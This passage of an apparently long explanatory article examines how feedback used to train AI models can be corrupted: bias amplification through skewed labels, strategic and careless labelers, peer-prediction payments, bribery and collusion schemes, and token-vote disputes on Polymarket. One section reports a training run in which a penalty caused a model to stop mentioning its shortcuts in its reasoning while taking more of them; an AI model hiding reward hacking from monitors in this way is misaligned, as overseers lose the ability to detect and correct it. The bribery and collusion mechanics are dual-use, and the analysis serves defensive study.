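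The skewed labels could also affect a model that did not link the word to quality. Training on them raised the share of answers with the word from 10.0% to 21.4% in one clean model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. In a separate test of the data mix, skewed pairs amplified the bias when they made up 5% of the comparisons.

Existing defenses that reduced the bias also limited how much the answers improved. With two reward models designed to resist this kind of error, the word appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models beat the starting version only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the win rate rose above 90%, but the word appeared in every answer. Repeatedly collecting new labels suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved less.

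This experiment shows that honest labels are not enough, but it doesn't show that the problem is common. The researchers deliberately built the link between the word and quality into the model, and they say it is an open question whether such links occur naturally.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google reported a case in which a developer weakened this oversight by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to earn a high grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

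The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main ones in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts taken that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

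Someone relying on the reasoning alone would therefore have missed about one shortcut in nine at first and more than one in three later. If the 26% increase applies to all shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Someone counting only the mentioned ones would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

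### A price without a buyer

Google's training run had no attacker, and nobody spent anything to create the false impression. The tampering experiment used no false labels. A manipulation cost of zero is correct in both cases, but it is useless for comparing signals because it would be zero for both a fragile grader and a robust one.

Distance is more informative here as a measure of how much optimization a grader can take before quality falls, regardless of who or what applies it. The developer also chooses how much optimization to apply, but never sets an attacker's budget. Finding the limit requires some measure of true quality, though. Gao and colleagues had one built into their setup, whereas a developer would have to pay trusted people to judge answers at several distances.

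A limit on distance does little against a flaw that is already common. If "AI" appeared in 19.4% of the answers to every prompt, a model could start using it every time at a KL divergence of only 1.6. In the illustration of best-of-*n*, quality is still improving at that distance.

Deterrents such as higher account prices, identity checks and the threat of dismissal also fail, because a training process has no gain to give up or reputation to lose. Detection still matters, because the developer can then stop the run or change the grader.

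The two kinds of corruption can also combine. Hahm and colleagues warn that an adversary could deliberately cause alignment tampering. The attacker would pay only to introduce the bias, because the developer would pay for the training that amplifies it.

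## What happens to the cost when labelers have aims of their own?

Unlike an attacker who has to pay for access to a feedback signal, a hired labeler earns the same wage for false labels as for honest ones. The labeler's incentive to lie therefore depends on whether misreporting brings any gain. Under a strategyproof rule, no single participant gains by misreporting, whatever the others do, so the rule protects the signal even when lying is free.

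### One labeler against ten

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models *k* labelers who disagree about what makes a good answer. Each labeler values answers according to personal weights on a shared list of features, labels *n* assigned comparisons, and wants the trained model to suit those weights. A strategic labeler can label as if they held different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across all labelers.

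Labelers never state how much weight they give each feature of an answer, so the developer infers it from how consistently each labeler chooses. A labeler who always picks the answer with a certain feature, other things being equal, appears to give that feature a very large weight.

One of their proofs shows how a single labeler can exploit this. For example, suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about humor, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about rhyme. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on the rest. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on humor and 0.995 on rhyme. With honest labels, A has a total value of 9.9 and B has 0.1, so the developer trains the model to give A.

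The eleventh labeler then labels as if only rhyme mattered, with a weight of 10. B's apparent total rises to 9.95, just above A's 9.9, and the model learns to give B. The eleventh labeler gains 0.1, while the other ten lose 9.9 in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues shrink B's humor score further to show that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the value in the worst case.

The method in this proof fits a separate reward model to each labeler and adds the results, so one labeler can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels, which limits each labeler's influence to their share of the data. One labeler among hundreds would therefore have less influence there than in this example. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a labeler can gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, a method that optimizes for the least satisfied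 labeler.

### Why strategyproof methods can be *k* times worse

A developer might respond by using only strategyproof methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s to prove that this can give much worse results. According to the theorem, if at least three candidates can win an election and chance plays no part, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

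The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own, and each voter becomes a labeler who gives a weight of 1 to their favorite, slightly less than 1 to their second choice and almost nothing to the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would therefore also be a strategyproof way to run the election. By the theorem, it must either always follow the same labeler's preferences or be limited to at most two answers that it can ever choose.

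Suppose there are ten labelers and the method always chooses Ana's favorite answer. She ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The method chooses A, whose total value is 1, although B's is almost 10. A method that only ever chooses between two answers can do even worse, because all ten labelers may agree that both are nearly worthless. With *k* labelers, a strategyproof method can therefore guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible value.

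Picking the dictator at random does not help. If every labeler has a different favorite but all share the same second choice, the dictator picks a favorite with a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice has a total value of almost *k*. More data does not help either, because the argument assumes that the developer knows everyone's preferences exactly.

### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by restricting the kinds of answers a model can give. Their method estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favorable weights within those margins. In the rhyme example, ten labelers give rhyme a weight of 0 and one gives it 10. The median is 0, so the exaggeration has no effect.

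Lying about the direction of a preference doesn't help either. If a labeler likes a feature but the median weight is negative, claiming to like it more leaves the median unchanged, and claiming to dislike it can only lower the median.

This reasoning requires that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. Often it can't, since no answer is both very brief and very detailed. Labelers can then gain by misreporting again. Suppose three labelers give two features the weights (2, 0.6), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the only possible answers are A, with features (0.5, 0.5), and B, with features (0.75, 0). The median weights are 1 and 0.6, so A wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The labeler with weights (2, 0.6) prefers B, valuing it at 1.5 and A at 1.3. If this labeler reports a weight of 0 for the second feature, that feature's median weight falls to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.50.

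Even when features vary freely, the guarantee is only approximate. The developer sees labels instead of weights, and an estimation error can give a median the wrong sign. With high probability, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is on the order of

κ√(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover more of what the trained model might do. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler halves the limit. The comparisons must cover even behavior that nobody wants, because a false report could steer the model toward it.

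If everyone is honest, the method's loss compared with the best model is at most on the order of √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), leaving out the coverage factor. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. To double the number of labelers without increasing the second term, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each labeler, or eight times as many in total.

The left-hand term also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as more labelers join. It does when opinions are spread symmetrically, but it may not when a minority cares much more than the majority. If 30% of labelers give a feature a weight of 10 and 70% give it −1, the mean is 2.3 but the median stays at −1 however many labelers there are. The method would then train the model to avoid a feature that raises the average value.

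### Misstating only the direction

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) conclude, more reassuringly, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as labelers become perfectly consistent, meaning that no labeler can gain by lying. In this limit, a false label can misstate which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. If all labelers contribute equally, the trained model serves each of them as well, on average, as one that picks a labeler at random for each question and follows that person's choice. A false label therefore only makes the answer the labeler dislikes more likely.

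When labels also reveal how strongly a labeler prefers an answer, labelers gain by exaggerating. Someone who would honestly choose an answer 73% of the time can pull the trained model further toward it by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that claiming a stronger preference always helps the labeler. But labelers can exaggerate no further than choosing their preferred answer every time, and if everyone does so, the result is the strategyproof rule. The strategyproof rule and the rule that uses preference strength also differ less as preferences become stronger. An honest labeler chooses against their own preference 27% of the time when the preferred answer leads by one point, but only 0.7% of the time when it leads by five.

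When developers train only on which answer raters preferred and discard the ratings of how much better it was, raters lose one way to influence training by exaggerating.

The result assumes that training comparisons resemble the choices the model will later face, and that the model chooses between answers with the probabilities it has learned. RLHF usually pushes a model further towards the highest-scoring answer, and a labeler can then gain by misreporting a preference. Suppose three labelers each compare every pair of answers A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C, and the third, Ben, ranks them B, A, C. A wins five comparisons and B wins four, so A gets the highest score. If Ben falsely reports that he prefers C to A, A and B tie with four wins each, and his favorite, B, has an even chance of being chosen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, traces this incentive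 to the Borda count, which reward models implicitly follow.

Following a random labeler can also sacrifice a lot of value. If one labeler gains 20 from an answer and nine lose 1 each, the answer is worth 11 in total, but a random labeler chooses it only 10% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such losses have no limit in the worst case. They found only limited losses in four datasets of real human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, so requiring strategyproofness may sacrifice much less value in practice than in the worst case.

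### Labelers who save effort

Many raters probably don't care how the model turns out and just want to finish sooner. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who reads each comparison carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise flips a coin. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the comparisons does the same damage, on average, as one who swaps a tenth of the labels at random, which is the lowest rate in Wu's experiment.

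Carelessness is hard to detect because many comparisons have no correct answer. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a careful rater and a careful expert agree only 52% of the time, while a rater choosing at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four public datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 labels from each rater to detect carelessness reliably. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts with time to check 100 to 500 of them could do much of the labeling themselves.

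Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice. Careful raters should usually repeat their choice, while those who choose at random repeat it half the time. This check works just as well on questions people disagree about, but it does not catch raters who always pick the longer answer or consistently favor a political party.

### Hidden test questions

Developers can also mix in comparisons with known answers and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions need a clear answer and should look like the ordinary ones. To find candidates, they pick the comparisons a reward model is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they checked, human labels matched the model's predictions for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

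They then tested 90 raters on Prolific. Some test questions were ordinary comparisons chosen this way, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who answered every test question correctly were more accurate on the rest of the work, and the gap was wider when the test questions were ordinary comparisons. The experiment shows that these questions help identify good raters, but it does not show that a bonus makes raters more careful.

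When a bonus depends on reaching a pass mark, adding test questions makes the result depend less on luck, so a rater can safely reduce their effort until they expect to score just above the mark. Paying in proportion to the test score works better in theory. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, quadrupling the number of monitored labels cuts the developer's loss from imperfect monitoring to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half with a pass mark.

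Hidden test questions offer little protection against a labeler who wants to steer the model. The labeler can answer clear questions honestly and misreport only on close ones, which have no known answer to check against.

### Paying raters by comparing their reports

Peer prediction pays raters based on how their reports relate to other raters' reports, so the developer doesn't need to know any correct answers. The simplest version pays a rater for agreeing with someone else who labeled the same comparison. But if everyone always picks the answer listed first, they all earn the full payment without reading anything.

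Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, avoid this by combining a bonus with a penalty. Suppose Maya compares A with B. She earns a dollar if her report matches that of a peer who compares C with B, and loses a dollar if it matches that of a peer who compares C with A. Two reports match if both favor the answer listed first or both favor the one listed second. If Maya prefers A, then B is probably weak, so C should beat it, and A is probably strong, so C should lose to it. An honest report therefore tends to earn the bonus and avoid the penalty. Writing a report as +1 for the answer listed first and −1 for the other, her payment in dollars is

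(*m* × *b* − *m* × *c*) / 2

where *m* is Maya's report, *b* is that of the bonus peer and *c* is that of the penalty peer.

For an illustration, assume that careful raters agree 75% of the time on the same comparison, and that Maya's honest report matches the bonus peer 60% of the time and the penalty peer 40% of the time. Reading carefully costs her 10 cents' worth of effort, and length has nothing to do with quality. Her average net earnings per comparison are:

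| Maya's method | Agreement pay, others honest | Agreement pay, all do the same | Bonus and penalty, others honest | Bonus and penalty, all do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | $0.65 | $0.65 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Flips a coin | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Picks the answer listed first | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Picks the longer answer | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.33 |

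When the other labelers are honest, careful work pays under the bonus and penalty as long as it costs less than 20 cents. If it cost 50 cents, the stakes would have to exceed $2.50 for careful work to pay. Always picking the answer listed first now earns nothing, even if everyone does it.

Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which all raters treat their own judgments in the same way. The proof doesn't cover the bottom row of the table, where raters use length instead of their judgment of quality. Length ranks the answers without noise, so raters who all rely on it earn more than honest ones.

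Evidence from real raters is also discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Raters paid by peer prediction soon settled on false reports that paid better, and they were less honest than people with no financial reason to be truthful. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that checking raters occasionally against a trusted evaluator, and paying them a flat rate the rest of the time, gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer trusted evaluations.

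Peer prediction can also discourage honest minority opinions. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) analyze a scheme in which raters rank several items and are paid for each pair they order the same way as a peer. They prove that honesty is the best choice, even for raters who dislike risk, if a peer is more likely to agree than disagree with each honest comparison. That condition is reasonable when everyone is trying to judge the same underlying quality, but it can fail when tastes differ. If 70% of raters reliably prefer formal answers, a rater who prefers informal ones matches a random peer 30% of the time by being honest and 70% of the time by lying.

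The bonus and penalty do put a price on deliberate misreporting. Maya earns an average of 20 cents for an honest report, before accounting for her effort, and loses an average of 20 cents for reporting the opposite, so each flipped label costs her 40 cents. Flipping 500 labels costs her $200, but a rater who values the result at more than that still gains. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that peer-prediction models assume people care only about their pay, not about how anyone uses their answers.

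### Better AI assistance, less checking

Raters increasingly start from an AI-suggested label and correct it if necessary. Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying such raters for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong and *e* the rater's effort, from 0 to 1. In their simplest example, the rater catches an AI error with probability *e*, and the effort costs *e*²/2 dollars. With a payment of *R* for each correct label, extra effort brings extra money only when the AI is wrong. The rater therefore chooses *e* = *Rp*, and the developer must pay *R* = *e*/*p* to maintain effort *e*. An effort of 0.8 costs the rater only $0.32, but maintaining it requires these payments:

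| AI error rate | Pay per correct label | Average accuracy pay per label | Average bonus with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | $0.64 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | $0.64 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 | $0.64 |

Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse and credit Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon with an earlier version of the result. They extend it to any payment that depends only on accuracy and rises with it, including payments based on random spot checks or agreement with other raters. More elaborate rules may lower the payment needed, but it still grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *p*, approaches zero. For a rater who is indifferent to risk, it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*.

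The proposed solution is for the developer to show the rater a wrong AI label in a random share of tasks and pay a bonus for correcting it. If the share is 10%, an $8 bonus keeps the rater's effort at 0.8, and bonuses average $0.64 per task, whatever the AI's error rate. This excludes the base wage and the cost of preparing the wrong labels. Ordinary hidden test questions don't maintain effort because the AI usually answers them correctly, so a rater can pass by accepting its suggestions.

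Planted errors have to look natural. The developer can alter a correct AI label or reuse a past mistake that someone has already corrected. Reused mistakes should be harder to recognize because they are real.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, combining it with a method that chooses which items to label. The combination reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives with about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. These savings come from simulations in which every rater responds to payments exactly as the formulas predict. Real raters may also misjudge how often the AI is wrong, which *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats as a separate influence on effort.

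Incentive collapse could make attacks easier. Someone who corrupts the AI assistant on a few rare subjects would leave its overall error rate almost unchanged, so raters paid for accuracy would have little reason to check its suggestions and could approve the false labels. Planted errors would keep them checking, but a developer can plant an error only where one answer is clearly wrong. When two answers are close in quality, a corrupted suggestion looks like a reasonable preference even to a careful rater.

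## What happens to the cost when labelers collude or take bribes?

Under the bonus and penalty, multiplying Maya's loss of 40 cents per flip by the number of flips gives the right cost only if her peers are honest. If a share *f* of them also flip their labels, she loses only

40 × (1 − 2*f*) cents per flip

When a quarter of a labeler's peers flip their labels, flipping one of hers costs her 20 cents, and when half do, it costs her nothing. When all of them do, she earns 40 cents more by flipping than by reporting honestly, because her payment depends only on how her report compares with theirs. A group earns exactly as much when everyone flips every label as when everyone is honest.

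The cost of a false label therefore depends on what the other raters do, or on what each rater expects them to do, and a briber can exploit this.

### A bribe that pays only if it fails

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, explained how such a bribe works and credited the idea to Andrew Miller (Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*). Suppose 101 raters judge which of two answers is better. Each earns $1 for reporting the same answer as the majority and nothing otherwise. All of them think A is better, but a briber wants B to win. The briber promises $1.01 to every rater who reports B if A wins, and nothing if B wins. A rater then earns:

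| | Most others report A | Most others report B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports A | $1.00 | $0 |
| Reports B | $1.01 | $1.00 |

Reporting B pays more in both columns, so even a rater who is certain the bribe will fail earns a cent more by accepting it. If the raters care only about money, B wins and the briber owes nothing.

Buying a majority one rater at a time, at $1.01 each, would have cost $51.51. The conditional bribe costs nothing if it succeeds, but raters have to believe that the briber could pay if it failed. The briber would owe the most, $50.50, if B lost narrowly with 50 reports. The briber must therefore hold that amount where the raters can count on it, for instance in a program that pays out automatically. The briber later gets this money back, and at an interest rate of 5% a year, tying it up for a week costs about five cents.

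An estimate of bribery's cost should therefore list the capital a briber needs separately from the briber's expected spending. In this example, the two amounts differ by a factor of about 1,000. The briber also spends the most when the attack fails. If 30 raters accept the bribe and A still wins, the briber pays $30.30.

### Deposits, secret ballots and honesty

A developer can increase the capital a briber needs by making raters put down a deposit. In a scheme Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, raters in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is, up to all of it. With deposits of $100, the briber has to promise each rater slightly more than $101 to cover the worst case, and needs about $5,050 in capital. A successful bribe still costs nothing, so deposits stop only bribers who can't raise the money. Many hourly labelers would presumably refuse to risk $100 on a single comparison.

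Another option is to let a later vote decide who deserves payment for an earlier one. A briber then has to corrupt every later vote too, which in theory takes unlimited capital. But Buterin points out that if a briber actually pays everyone in one distant round, raters have a reason to cooperate in all the rounds before it. People also value distant payments less, so the required capital is very large rather than unlimited.

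Raters could also try to take the briber's money without changing the result. If 60 of them report A, the true answer, and 41 report B, A wins and the briber pays $41.41. But each of the 60 could earn an extra cent by switching to B, and if enough of them do, B wins.

A secret ballot protects against bribery only if the votes stay secret permanently. If the briber can never find out who reported B, raters can accept the offer and still report honestly. Many online votes use a weaker method called commit-reveal, in which voters submit sealed votes and open them after voting closes. This hides the votes while they could still influence others, but the briber can check them before paying. On a labeling platform, a rater could also record the screen to prove to the briber what they reported.

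A defender can answer with a counter-bribe, such as $1.02 for anyone who reports A if B wins. Both offers now pay raters on the losing side, so neither report is always better and raters try to be in the minority. The result would probably be close, and the sponsor of the losing side would owe about $50. The counter-bribe makes the attack risky but does not ensure that the correct report wins.

Honest motives can do more, depending on how the developer pays. Suppose a rater would give up *h* dollars to avoid lying, and the developer pays *P* dollars for matching the majority. If the rater expects B to win, honesty is worth *h* and lying earns *P*. For the bribe to succeed, the briber must therefore spend at least

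the larger of 0 and *h* − *P*

on each false report. If *h* is 40 cents and *P* is $1, this is zero, because the developer's own bonus outweighs the rater's dislike of lying. If the developer pays a flat wage instead, *P* is zero and the briber has to spend 40 cents per report, or $20.40 for a majority of 51. Paying raters for agreement can therefore make them cheaper to bribe.

Buterin observes that Bitcoin has the same weakness. At the time, miners earned 25 coins for extending whichever version of the transaction record won, so an attacker should have been able to corrupt the record by promising them 25.01 coins for backing a false version that lost. Bitcoin survived anyway, and Buterin suggests that miners may be altruistic enough to leave attackers unsure of success.

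### Payments that resist a coalition

Raters can also collude without a briber, to earn more. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, use the example of a website that pays customers to report on a plumber. There is an 80% chance that the plumber is good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers, and a bad one satisfies 15%. The site pays $1.54 for a "good" report and $2.62 for a "bad" one, but only if the report matches another customer's.

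A satisfied customer thinks there is an 87% chance that the other customer was satisfied too, and so expects $1.34 for an honest report and 34 cents for a lie. A dissatisfied customer expects $1.60 for honesty and 60 cents for a lie. A customer who lies while the others are honest therefore loses an expected $1. But if all customers always report "bad", each earns $2.62, compared with an average of $1.40 if all are honest. Jurca and Faltings had already proved that every such payment rule for yes-or-no reports has this weakness if it compares each report with only one other.

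Their solution is to compare each report with at least three others and to pay most when all but one of them agree with it. Even a good plumber sometimes disappoints a customer, so the rule doesn't need to reward perfect agreement. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give formulas for the payments, all of which make lying alone cost at least $1. For the plumber, the average payments per report are:

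| Payment rule | All honest | All report "bad" | All report "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | $1.40 | $2.62 | $1.54 |
| Three comparisons, no protection against collusion | $1.15 | $3.27 | $1.55 |
| Three comparisons, agreed lies pay less than honesty | $1.30 | just under $1.30 | just under $1.30 |
| Three comparisons, agreed lies fall apart | $1.82 | $0 | $0 |

Removing the profit from lies that customers agree to tell adds 13% to the budget of the cheapest three-comparison rule. The strictest rule adds 58%, but under it a customer who expects everyone else to tell the same lie is better off not telling it.

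A better-organized group can still profit from colluding under the strictest rule. If three customers always report "bad" and the fourth always reports "good", each of the three earns $12.37 and the fourth earns almost nothing. If all four split the money equally, each gets about $9.28, five times the honest average. No payment rule can prevent collusion when all the raters take part and can share their pay.

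Stronger guarantees are possible if some raters stay honest. Jurca and Faltings looked for payments under which each colluder does best by telling the truth, whatever the other colluders report, and proved that none exist once more than half of the raters collude. Below that limit, protection can be cheap: with four customers, resisting a pair of colluders who don't share money costs an average of $1.25 per report, 9% more than the payment rule without protection against collusion.

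They also calculated the payments for 5,000 randomly generated problems with 6 to 26 reports. The budget grew exponentially once the coalition exceeded about a third of the raters, so they suggest a third as the practical limit.

A person with several accounts can move money between them freely. Jurca and Faltings designed payments under which such a person earns the most by reporting the true number of good and bad experiences across the accounts. In most of the random problems, such payments existed even with only one honest rater. They cost more than the payments needed to deter an equally large group that can't share money, and the cost grew exponentially once the person controlled more than half of all accounts.

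These budgets also have to grow with what a colluder can gain from outside. The plumber figures assume that a lie only needs to cost the liar $1. If a bribe is worth $50 per false report, the $1.25 becomes about $63. The formulas require everyone to agree in advance on how likely good and bad experiences are, which is less realistic for preference labels than for the hypothetical plumber.

Later payment rules compare reports across several tasks, as Maya's does, but raters can still earn more by agreeing on some lies than by reporting honestly. They may not need much planning to do so, judging by how soon the raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk settled on their agreement.

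### Just below half and just above

The limit of one half reappears when a developer takes the median of the ratings. Suppose honest raters score an answer between 60 and 80 out of 100, spread evenly over that range, and colluders all give it 100:

| Share of raters colluding | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 10% | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| 30% | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| 49% | 79.6 | 84.7 |
| 51% | 100 | 85.3 |

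Colluders who make up less than half of the raters can't push the median above the highest honest score, but a majority can choose the median. In a group of 100 raters, the first 49 colluders raise the median by 9.6 points and the next two raise it by 20.4. An average price per rater hides this jump. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, describes a similar jump for blockchains, which can resist attackers up to a certain size but cost nothing to attack for anyone larger.

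When several raters vote on each comparison, colluders need a majority only among the raters who see it. Suppose 20% of a large pool collude, honest raters always agree, and the developer assigns raters at random. Colluders then control 10% of comparisons with three raters each and 2% with nine. But if 60% of the pool colludes, larger panels help the colluders, who control 65% of comparisons with three raters and 73% with nine.

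Training on individual labels has no such jump. As Wu's experiment showed, each additional false label weakens the reward model's signal, and a coalition can do damage long before it has a majority.

### A few trusted ratings

A developer can get past the one-half limit by using a small number of trusted ratings. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection. A share α of the raters is reliable. The others can collude and report anything, and they may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager doesn't know who is reliable but can rate a few items personally.

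Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are better, so they form one large group with similar ratings. If 30% of raters are reliable, the data can contain at most three separate groups of that size. The manager rates a few items, compares each large group's ratings with those, and keeps the group that matches best. Two raters seldom rate the same items, so the method first estimates the missing ratings by assuming that most raters follow one of a few patterns.

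The personal ratings are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Colluders could then copy the reliable raters' behavior exactly but apply it to the wrong items, and the raters' ratings alone would not show which group was honest.

Suppose the manager wants to select a share β of the items and will accept an average quality up to ε below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the required numbers of ratings are

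1 / (βα³ε⁴) from each rater, and 1 / (βε²) from the manager

The number of ratings needed from the manager and from each rater doesn't grow with the number of raters. But with 40% of raters reliable, selecting the top tenth of items to within 0.1 takes about 1,000 ratings from the manager and 1.6 million from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's number is close to the minimum and say that the raters' number probably isn't. The theorem therefore proves that a reliable majority isn't necessary, but it doesn't give a practical way to do without one.

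Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extend the idea to many other kinds of learning. If half of a dataset is real and the other half is a shifted copy of it, no method can determine which half is real. A method can still return a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A few verified data points are then enough to choose from the list, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

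However, the final answer can't be better than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough lists, which left large errors even after the best entry was picked using the verified data. The paper therefore studies when a list can be both short and accurate.

With trusted ratings, bribing 60% of the raters may no longer be enough, but the manager's 1,000 ratings become a much more valuable target. The method can also exclude honest raters. If they fall into several groups with different tastes, it keeps only the group closest to the manager.

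### Finding the cheapest coalition

A briber who can't rely on a conditional promise has to decide whom to pay. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) examines how hard it is to work out whether a given budget can make a chosen candidate win. It focuses mainly on elections where the candidate with the most votes wins.

If every voter has one vote and costs the same to bribe, the briber can simply keep paying supporters of whichever candidate is ahead, one at a time, until the chosen candidate wins or the money runs out.

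When votes have different weights, a briber who always picks the voter with the most votes can lose. Suppose Ann has two supporters with four votes each, Bob has one with five votes, and the briber's candidate, Cleo, has one with two votes. The briber can afford to bribe only one voter. Bribing Bob's supporter gives Cleo seven votes, but Ann still wins with eight. Bribing one of Ann's supporters gives Cleo six votes, against five for Bob and four for Ann, so Cleo wins.

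Faliszewski and colleagues found fast methods for elections in which voters differ only in weight or only in price. If they differ in both, the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For example, if each voter's price equals their weight, everyone opposes the briber's candidate, and the budget is half of the total price, the briber must find a group of voters whose weights add up to exactly half of the total, which is a well-known hard problem.

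*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) later showed that bribery remains intractable in two special cases with a "frugal" briber. It argues that this strengthens the view that bribery may be infeasible in practice.

Relying on NP-completeness to protect feedback signals from bribery seems too optimistic. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a briber needs only a coalition they can afford, which may be much easier to find than the cheapest one. Faliszewski and colleagues also show that the problem becomes easy again if either the prices or the weights are small whole numbers. Wages in dollars and label counts both tend to be small whole numbers. If only 13 people matter, a computer can check all 8,191 possible coalitions almost instantly.

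### Votes by token holders

Thirteen is a realistic number for some votes with real money at stake. Polymarket, a prediction market, settles many of its bets through a system called UMA. Someone proposes a result and puts up a bond, and the result stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. When someone does object, holders of UMA's token vote on the result by sealed ballot, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

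These votes settle bets instead of training AI, but the incentives are close to those in Buterin's example. In practice, a vote counts as incorrect if it loses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, notes that voters therefore have a reason to agree with the majority even when they think it is wrong. The system usually works because voters expect each other to pick the obvious truth.

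UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from a false result. But someone who already holds the tokens doesn't have to buy them, and a briber may not have to either. The SoK survey found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held more than 65%, enough to pass a result.

In March 2025, there was a disputed vote over a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. About $7 million was at stake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. No agreement had been reached, but the market resolved to "yes". Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

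Reports differ on how much one large holder contributed. ForkLog relayed an allegation that a single holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes. Cryptonewz (2025) identified a holder with about 1.3 million tokens who voted "yes", and reported that UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. Even if the 25% figure is right, many other holders must have voted "yes" too. They may have read the contract differently or wanted to be on the winning side.

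A much larger bet was stuck in a dispute in June 2026. Traders had staked $345 million on whether the United States and Iran would make peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. An ambiguous contract makes bribery easier because voters can't count on each other to pick an obvious answer, and a bribed vote looks much like an honest one.

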